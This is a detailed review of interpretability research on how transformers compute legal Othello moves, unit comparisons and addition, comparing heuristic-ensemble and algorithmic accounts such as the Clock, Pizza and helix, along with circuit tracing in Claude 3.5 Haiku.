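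The note also explains how the rule checks B4. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry the information that B4 appeared earlier. If B4 did not appear, another neuron activates and suppresses neuron 421. The corresponding check for C4 has not been traced.

This is good evidence for one heuristic, because we know its conditions, its effect, part of its wiring and the cases where it fails. It is much weaker evidence about the whole board, since the rule accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change at C4 in the original example and doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network combines a great many such rules. They point out that the probe's reading of a square often goes up and down across layers 0 to 4, as it would if imperfect rules were correcting one another. They call this their best guess and say they cannot rule out that the network also learned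 a single succinct algorithm.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

Once the network has represented the board, it has to find the legal moves. A move is legal only if at least one line runs from the empty square through one to six opposing discs to one of the player's own. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 such patterns and treat each MLP neuron as a detector that is either on or off. They score each detector by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines how often a pattern is present when the neuron is on with how often the neuron is on when the pattern is present.

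Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons each scored above 0.99 at detecting a group of patterns that all make the same square legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and allowing a neuron's patterns to belong to different squares raises coverage to 90.6%. The 90.6% figure means less because, without the one-square requirement, a neuron that is always on would perfectly detect the group of all patterns.

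The first figure may be too low. Counting lines from all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036 patterns, but 76 of them would make a move legal on one of the four centre squares. Those squares are never empty, so these patterns never occur. If none of the 76 were counted as covered, the neurons cover about 81% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

Ablation gives weaker results. Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its square by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of the other squares by 0.03%, so the effect is specific to the right square but small. Several neurons may detect the same pattern, in which case removing one does little damage, as with the arithmetic rules. The neuron may instead detect the pattern but contribute little, and removing one neuron at a time can't show which explanation is right.

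In layer 7 the effect reverses. Removing a pattern neuron there raises the probability of its square by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues connect this to the training target, which gives every legal move the same probability. Without this suppression, a move that is legal along three lines could get more support than a move that is legal along one.

Other neurons, which Lin and colleagues call clock neurons, respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The move number alone helps predict which moves are legal, because corner squares are impossible in the first few moves and much more likely to be legal near the end. Lin and colleagues have not shown how the network uses these neurons.

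### Decision trees in place of neurons

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules and allowed more varied conditions. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted activation. The questions could concern 320 facts, five for each of the 64 squares: whether it is mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the last move, and whether the last move flipped it. They trained the trees on data from 6,000 games.

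One of their examples is a diagonal pattern. They number the columns from 0, so part of the board looks like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | | |
| **D** | | theirs | |
| **E** | | | mine |

Suppose a neuron's decision tree tests whether C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs and E2 is empty. If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, E2 must be mine, and the tree predicts a high activation. This path can be written as a rule: C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine. When the rule holds, C0 is a legal move because a disc there would trap the disc on D1. If another path also ends in a high activation, its conditions form a second rule, joined to the first by OR. A researcher can then enter a pattern and get a list of all the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

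*othello gpt 1* (2025) finds such a rule without a tree, by comparing a neuron's weights with the directions that the board probes use. One neuron in layer 5 is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and its output marks F2 as legal. This supports the tree method, because the weights yield the same type of rule without any fitting to activations.

Singh and colleagues measured each tree by its $R^2$, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts. In layer 5, one of the two layers where the method works best, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) had an $R^2$ above 0.7. Simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of a few board features, did worse.

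They then replaced the well-predicted neurons with their trees, layer by layer, except in layer 7, which simple rules describe poorly. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or set them to their average activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture some of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves, which a high $R^2$ alone could not show.

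But the trees have an advantage over the neurons they replace, because they receive the true board as input. A tree in layer 1 can use the correct colour of C4 before the network has computed it, so the tree may add correct information as well as imitate the neuron. Trees that used the network's own board representation predicted activations about equally well, but Singh and colleagues ran these tests with the trees that used the true board. The problem is less serious in layers 5 and 6, where the network's board representation is nearly complete. A stronger test would give each tree only the information available at its layer.

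### How specific the rules are

If a neuron detects a particular line, removing that neuron should affect a move only when that line makes the move legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two lines of three squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons whose rules match the first line to zero, then compared positions where only the first line is present with positions where only the second is.

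| Effect of removing the neurons | 60 squares, matching line | 60 squares, other line | 48 squares, matching line | 48 squares, other line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Average drop in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Share falling below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share falling below 1% of original probability | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

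The strictest measure shows the largest difference. For 48 of the squares, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of matching positions and 0.76% of the others, a tenfold difference. The average drop in probability is only about twice as large for the matching line, whether we count 48 squares or all 60. Singh and colleagues excluded the 12 squares around the centre after finding weaker results there, and suggest that the neurons for those squares share more of their behaviour.

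The network's accuracy is a poor measure of damage in this experiment because a legal move counts as an error only if it ranks below an illegal one. Accuracy fell only to 99.4% for the matching line across all 60 squares. In one example, the logit for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, making the move about 90 times less likely relative to a legal move whose logit stayed the same. The prediction still counted as correct because the illegal moves had logits near 2.19.

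But when the researchers removed every neuron they could match to the line, the square still kept at least a tenth of its original probability in 71% of matching positions. They conclude that other mechanisms also support the move.

### The neurons without a rule

Over half of the neurons in layer 5 have no accurate tree. One possible reason is that each path through a tree is limited to four questions. A line with three opposing discs has five conditions: an empty square, three of the opponent's discs, and one of the player's own. Of the 960 patterns that can occur, 428 have at least five conditions, so no path can state them in full. But longer lines are rarer in play, so the limit may explain only a small share of these neurons. Others may respond to quantities that vary continuously, or may make sense only as part of a group.

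The missing trees are therefore not evidence of a hidden algorithm, and we can't assume that those neurons follow longer rules of the same kind. Singh and colleagues showed that a bag of heuristics describes a large part of the step from board to legal moves. Their method describes the earlier layers, which build the board, less well.

Jim Maar's 2025 study, based on his bachelor's thesis, is about that earlier step. He found that attention copies tile colours from earlier positions in the game, so the network does not have to derive each colour again with rules like the one for A4. Copying a colour is more general than checking three particular squares, but it can't replace the rules altogether, because a layer can copy only what earlier layers computed at those positions, which may be a provisional version of the board.

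Maar also tried to explain the flips with rules. Each rule specified a tile, a direction and the number of discs that must flip before the line reaches that tile. He hypothesized that neurons applying these rules would be active when the rule held and inactive otherwise, but the hypothesis failed. A different set of rules might still work, but this failure is a reason not to extend the A4 result to the whole board. Singh and colleagues describe the circuits Maar found as global and explicitly not rule-based.

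The network also stores the board in a format that is shared across squares, even if the rules that read the board are specific to particular squares. A linear probe has one direction for each combination of square and label, 192 in all. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that these directions share parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each colour, and a single matrix that combines them. The original linear probes can be recovered from these parts.

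This format can serve more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar transformers on variants of the game. In one variant only the outermost two trapped discs flip, and in another the trapped discs disappear. In models that learned two games at once, a probe trained on one game's boards could be used to edit the other game's boards almost as well as that game's own probe. When a list of moves fits both games, a mechanism in the middle layers determines which game's rules the model applies, and the researchers could steer this mechanism. A shared board with a switch between rule systems is more organised than a collection of independent rules, although the researchers did not test what individual neurons do.

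Even an exact procedure can look like many local checks when it runs in parallel, so whether to call the whole mechanism an algorithm is a separate question.

### Errors and other training games

Othello-GPT's top choice is an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, an error that a simple Othello program never makes. Lin and colleagues suggest that these errors may be rare cases the heuristics don't handle, but they did not trace any of them to a particular rule.

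*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses a broader measure of error, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This total increases as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. It can be higher than the earlier figure because many illegal moves can each receive a little probability even when the top choice is legal. The increase fits a bag of heuristics, since late positions have long histories and many repeated flips, but it would also fit any other approximate method with only eight layers.

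The training games make a large difference. Cao and colleagues recount earlier experiments with a version trained on championship games. This version may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Championship games cover only a narrow part of what is legal, so a network can predict them well by relying on familiar sequences. We therefore can't infer how the championship version works from the rules found in the random-game version, although both have the same task.

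Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what Othello models carry over to new tasks. They fine-tuned the models on small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A model whose predictions depend on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should be able to give different labels to different boards. But the models' predictions depended more on which moves were legal next, and different boards with the same legal moves tended to get the same label.

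Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign of heuristics specific to the original task. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a probe shows that the board is present in the network, while fine-tuning shows which information the network most readily uses for something new. A network whose later layers mostly detect legal moves could easily pass the probe test and fail the fine-tuning test. But the result doesn't show how the network finds legal moves, since an exact procedure trained for the same purpose might also leave legal moves as the easiest information to reuse.

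### A written surrogate for a whole decision

Singh and colleagues fitted a separate tree to each neuron. Sasaki and colleagues instead modeled a network's decision as a whole, for questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". They tested seven language models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

The correct answer depends on a quantity they call the margin,

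$$QM = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numerals, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger when the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute about 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger. All the models did well when the margin was far from zero and became much less accurate near it.

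A model that converted both lengths to metres with some imprecision would also have trouble with close comparisons, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models use heuristics. The researchers therefore measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, and trained simple weighted sums of cues to predict that preference, using 20,000 comparisons for training and 5,000 for testing. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" comparisons have a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, so the longer length is less than about 1.6 times the shorter.

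| Cues in the surrogate | $R^2$, all comparisons | $R^2$, close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact differences between numerals and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

In the close comparisons, which are the most informative, the exact margin explains almost none of the model's preference, but two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explain about three quarters of it. The surrogate with these two cues predicts the same preference for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because in both pairs the first numeral is larger and the second unit is larger. But 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer, so a model that follows the surrogate must get one of the pairs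 wrong.

Because the surrogate is linear, it could understate how well the exact margin predicts the model's preference across all comparisons. If the preference stops growing once the margin is large, a straight line will fit it badly even if the model computes the margin perfectly. This doesn't explain why the crude cues still predict the preference in close comparisons, where the margin varies little.

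### Changing one cue inside the model

A surrogate that predicts a model's answers may use cues that are absent from the model. To check for this, Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching for quantities that are spread over many neurons. The method requires a hypothesis about which quantities the model computes. In this case, the hypothesized quantities are the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, both on a logarithmic scale.

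The hidden state at one layer and token is a vector $\mathbf{h}$. The method learns a rotation $\mathbf{R}$, which re-expresses the vector in new coordinates without losing any information. It reserves one block of the new coordinates for the numeral difference, another for the unit difference, and leaves the remainder alone. The researchers then run the model on a base question $b$ and on two source questions, $s_1$ and $s_2$. They build a new hidden state

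$$\mathbf{h}^* = \mathbf{R}^{-1}\left(P_0\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{h}(b) + P_1\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{h}(s_1) + P_2\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{h}(s_2)\right),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ keep only the blocks for the two differences and $P_0$ keeps the remainder. The model continues from this state and produces an answer.

In one example, the base question is "300 cm or 2 m", where 300 cm is larger. The first source is "110 cm or 1.2 m", with a numeral difference of 1.96. The second is "7 mm or 4 m", with a unit difference of −3. These differences sum to −1.04, so the model should now choose the second quantity, 2 m, even though the question still contains 300 cm. Training adjusts the rotation so that the model's answers match such predictions as often as possible. The researchers then test the rotation on 1,000 new combinations, half of which should change the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

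The interventions worked best at the last token of the second unit. There, intervening on the numeral and unit differences had the highest success rate in every reported layer. Three other sets of quantities did better than chance but worse than the two differences: the two lengths on a common scale, the two numerals and two units separately, and the numeral difference with each unit on its own. Every set used 1,024 coordinates in total, so the advantage doesn't come from changing more of the hidden state. The ranking was the same with totals between 256 and 2,048.

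The interventions are evidence that the model represents and uses the two differences, but they don't show that it combines them heuristically. The predicted answer in each intervention depends on whether the two differences add up to more than zero, which is the exact rule for comparing quantities. A model that computed each difference precisely and added them correctly would pass the same test. The evidence for heuristics comes from the errors and the surrogate. The interventions indicate that the model relies more on separate numeral and unit information than on two converted lengths.

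Interventions near the boundary could distinguish between these possibilities. For example, one could hold the unit difference at −2 and change the numeral difference from 1.96 to 2.04. A model that adds the differences exactly should change its answer, while one that uses only the direction of each difference should not. Sasaki and colleagues caution that these interventions, like the weighted sum, do not single out one mechanism or identify the components that carry it out.

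The results also apply only to models that answer immediately. The researchers looked at sample outputs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first. It often converted the units explicitly and correctly, but for easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

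## Rival accounts of the same additions

Other researchers studied nearly the same language models as Nikankin and colleagues and concluded that the models add by running an algorithm. They took the idea from work on much smaller networks, for which an earlier team could write almost the whole computation as a formula.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition starts over when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus, as the hours on a clock start over after 12. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs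 rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what it had learned. The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it needs the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb),$$

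where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* uses the sum 55 + 71 to show that a single circle scores the right answer only slightly above its closest rivals. If the numbers are in their usual order around the circle, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make 14 score higher. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

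The five scores add up like the votes in the 7 + 8 table, but here one short formula produces every vote for every pair of numbers.

The evidence for this formula is unusually complete. The weights that connect the 512 neurons to the 113 answers consist almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the total in size. At each frequency, the sine or cosine of the summed angle explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the signal that the neurons send to the output. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the error on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the formula seems to capture the useful part of the network's computation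 and omit some of its noise.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar check on small models that learned modular addition in several artificial languages. Five wave components of the MLP activations, together with their average, were enough to preserve the solution, and the models performed well only with those components.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the circular mechanism during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The mechanism grew gradually alongside the memorised answers while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. That accuracy jumped when training later removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore contain two mechanisms for the same task, and measuring its accuracy alone would not reveal the second one.

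### A different method with the same circles

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that finding circles is not enough to identify the algorithm. They trained two kinds of small network on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had constant attention weights, so it lacked the usual means of multiplying one number's sines and cosines by the other's. Both solved the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard transformer added angles as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

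The network with constant attention averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 12 and 5 all add up to 5 o'clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The region around each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. It needs only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

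The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The two methods therefore give different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

In the Pizza, the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, and in the Clock it does not. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means strong dependence. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When the researchers kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

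With that one circle, the network got only 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. So even a network with a clear algorithm may run several imperfect copies of it and add up their results.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither method, and showed that gradual changes to the architecture could cause a sharp switch between the two. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews further cases in which training settings led to different circuits, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover them all.

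### Numbers on a helix

In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found wave-like components, or Fourier features, in the number representations of a larger model. They mainly studied a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic, which needed these components to add. According to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), slow waves represent a number's approximate size and fast waves represent properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the components matter but regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism.

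Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues had studied the first two models and an earlier version of the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested each model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number $a$ by the vector

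$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^T,$$
$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the model's residual stream. With a single period, the curve would go round in a circle and climb steadily as $a$ increases, which makes it a helix.

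The researchers' expectations partly shaped their choice of periods. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out when they analysed GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 359, but period 2 disappeared when they included 360. They chose a period of 100 partly because the decimal system made it plausible. The patching tests described below provide better support for the choice.

For 36 + 59, each circle converts the two numbers into angles, and the sum of the angles gives one fact about the answer.

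| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Fact about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart there. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. If each of the four circles contributes the cosine of a number's angle from the right answer, with equal weights, the right answer, 95, scores 4 and 96 scores about 1.1.

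The straight-line part of the helix would not be precise enough by itself either. A line fits GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997. But when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

By the same calculation, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 85 and 105, at about 3.8. They agree with 95 on every circle except the one with period 100. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Forgetting to carry would also give answers 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry. They think the errors occur when the model reads the answer from the helix. But a bag of heuristics could make the same mistakes if its rules for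 the last digit were more reliable than its rules for size.

### Testing the helix against other descriptions

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in an addition and ran the model on the changed version. They then replaced the residual stream at that number's token with the helix for the original number and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. For comparison, they inserted the actual state from the original addition and three other approximations of it. They compared the average rises at the layer where each replacement worked best.

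| State inserted for the first number | Rise in the original answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Actual state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in the number, with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered more of the effect than the nine directions of greatest variation, even though those directions come from the data and the helix has to follow a fixed formula. The result held for numbers the researchers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no effect. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

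The helix also did better than the nine directions when GPT-J subtracted 23, but worse when the model multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5. The model probably also has other representations of numbers, which it uses for other operations.

These tests concern the two inputs. For the calculation itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a version of the Clock and trace it through the 28 layers of GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the answer's score.

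The researchers divided the MLPs this way by comparing each one's direct effect on the output with its total effect, which includes its effect through later layers. Layers 14 to 18 affect the answer mostly through later layers, and the helix of the sum describes their output increasingly well. From layer 19, the direct effects grow and the helix describes the output less well. The neurons' inputs follow the same division, with earlier neurons depending more on the two separate numbers and later ones more on the sum.

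The researchers also tested the model's neurons. They selected 4,587 of them, about 1% of the total, and set the others to their average activations. The model still got 80% of the additions right. They then replaced the input to each selected neuron with a formula made of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, using the same four periods. With these formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the actual inputs. The method resembles replacing Othello neurons with decision trees, and the result shows that waves capture much of what the neurons respond to. But the formulas lose about a quarter of the performance, and each has up to 27 adjustable numbers, so it could fit a range of patterns.

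Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the most important step, how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but the Pizza networks start and end with circles and do something else in between. A model that represents every number as a helix would also represent the answer as one, whatever method it used to add. The helix of the sum is therefore better evidence for how the model represents the answer than for the Clock.

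The evidence for the Clock is weakest in Llama3.1-8B, where inserting the helix of the sum at the last token has less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is due to Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. They also point out that some neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study of Llama3-8B have activation patterns unlike any they found in GPT-J, and they allow that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble". The most detailed evidence for the two accounts therefore comes from different models, GPT-J for the Clock and Llama3-8B for heuristics.

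### The same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, computes 36 + 59. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a substitute for the MLP layers. The substitute has many more units, called features, and is trained to reproduce the MLP outputs with few features active at a time.

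An attribution graph maps how this replacement model processes one prompt. Its nodes include the tokens, the active features and the possible answers, and each arrow shows how much one node adds to the activity of another. The researchers remove the weaker nodes and arrows, then group features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on texts where the original was right but not very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two models' outputs identical, but nobody can interpret these terms. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another. The two models may still work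 differently, so the researchers have to check the graph by changing activations in the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The procedure doesn't have to carry a 1, as long as the approximate sum is less than 5 away from the correct one.

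Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the activity of groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The answer kept its approximate size, but its last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted that path but not the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore largely separate in the model itself, though the exact answers after suppression are hard to predict.

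When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described a different method, saying that it had added the units to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Their graph for this longer conversation contained the same groups of features as before and gave no evidence of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add through a separate process. Its account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism.

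The features for last digits are also active outside written sums. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 support the answer 9 by default, but they also supply 9 to the multiplication when the context requires another step.

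Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as several heuristics and find no single coherent procedure, which broadly agrees with Nikankin and colleagues. But the features depend on one another, so they are more organised than an unordered combination of rules. For example, the feature for sums ending in 5 depends on the feature for 6 + 9, which in turn depends on the last digits of both numbers.

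The extra step has a mathematical reason. Suppose that a feature adds up one signal from each number and becomes active above a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four signals. Such a feature cannot detect only sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. The argument also bears on the neuron for subtractions with results from 150 to 180. Both 226 − 68 and 168 − 10 equal 158, so a simple neuron that responded to them would also have to respond to 226 − 10, which is 216, or 168 − 68, which is 100. A clean stripe therefore suggests that earlier layers have already combined the numbers. Llama's gated neurons can partly avoid this limit because they multiply two signals, so the argument is only suggestive for them.

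### How far the accounts conflict

A neuron whose activation follows a wave with period 10 and a peak at 5 is most active when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues labelled each neuron using only the calculations that activate it most, so they would give this neuron the rule "the result ends in 5". They would similarly give a neuron with period 100 a rule for a range of results. Many of the same neurons could therefore count as heuristics in their study and as parts of a helix in the other.

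Each method also favours its own kind of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves, so they could find only waves. Anthropic trained its replacement model to keep few features active, which could break up a smooth wave into several narrow detectors. Ameisen and colleagues say that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the features look like more and less precise versions of the Clock. But other important features respond to sums that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves with the four periods do not describe them. The helix account therefore probably leaves something out, even if it describes most of the mechanism.

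Small networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had no simple algorithm like the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the wrong choice of waves. If the modulus is a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, or 1. When the author arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. A mechanism that looks like a large, disorderly collection may only need a better description, though we can't assume that one always exists.

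Several later works try to reconcile the two accounts of addition. *Addition in Four Movements* divides earlier research into an algorithmic and a heuristic camp, and aims to connect them with a layer-by-layer account of Llama-3-8B. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark discovered the same trick, which is to represent a number on several circles at once. This reading fits the rules for remainders that Nikankin and colleagues found, but it leaves out their other kinds of rule and their conclusion that the models do not use a robust algorithm.

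In the most detailed attempt, Feucht and colleagues sorted the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B by period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). Neuron 8887, for instance, has period 5. In problems about hours, one part responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5, and the neuron multiplies the two signals.

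The output of such a neuron makes sense only in combination with the others. Each neuron adds an arrow on the circle for its period, and its activation determines the arrow's length. When the problem is four hours after 18:00, the arrows on the circle with period 5 add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons for periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their own circles. So the single neurons behave like heuristics while each group computes an angle, as the Clock requires. This also supplies part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, and does so in the Llama family, where their evidence was weakest.

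Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead kept them and removed all the other MLP neurons in layer 18, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the additional errors involved two large numbers, perhaps because the selection missed some neurons with long periods. These experiments covered only layer 18, so many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled in later layers could still implement separate rules.

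### Predictions that differ

The accounts differ on how active a neuron should be when its supposed rule does not apply. A neuron that follows a strict rule for results ending in 5 should be equally inactive for results ending in 4 and in 0. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10, peaking at 5, should be fairly active for 4, less active for 3 and least active for 0. Du and colleagues' results give some support to the wave account, since the digits they found hardest to exchange lie almost or exactly opposite each other on the circle.

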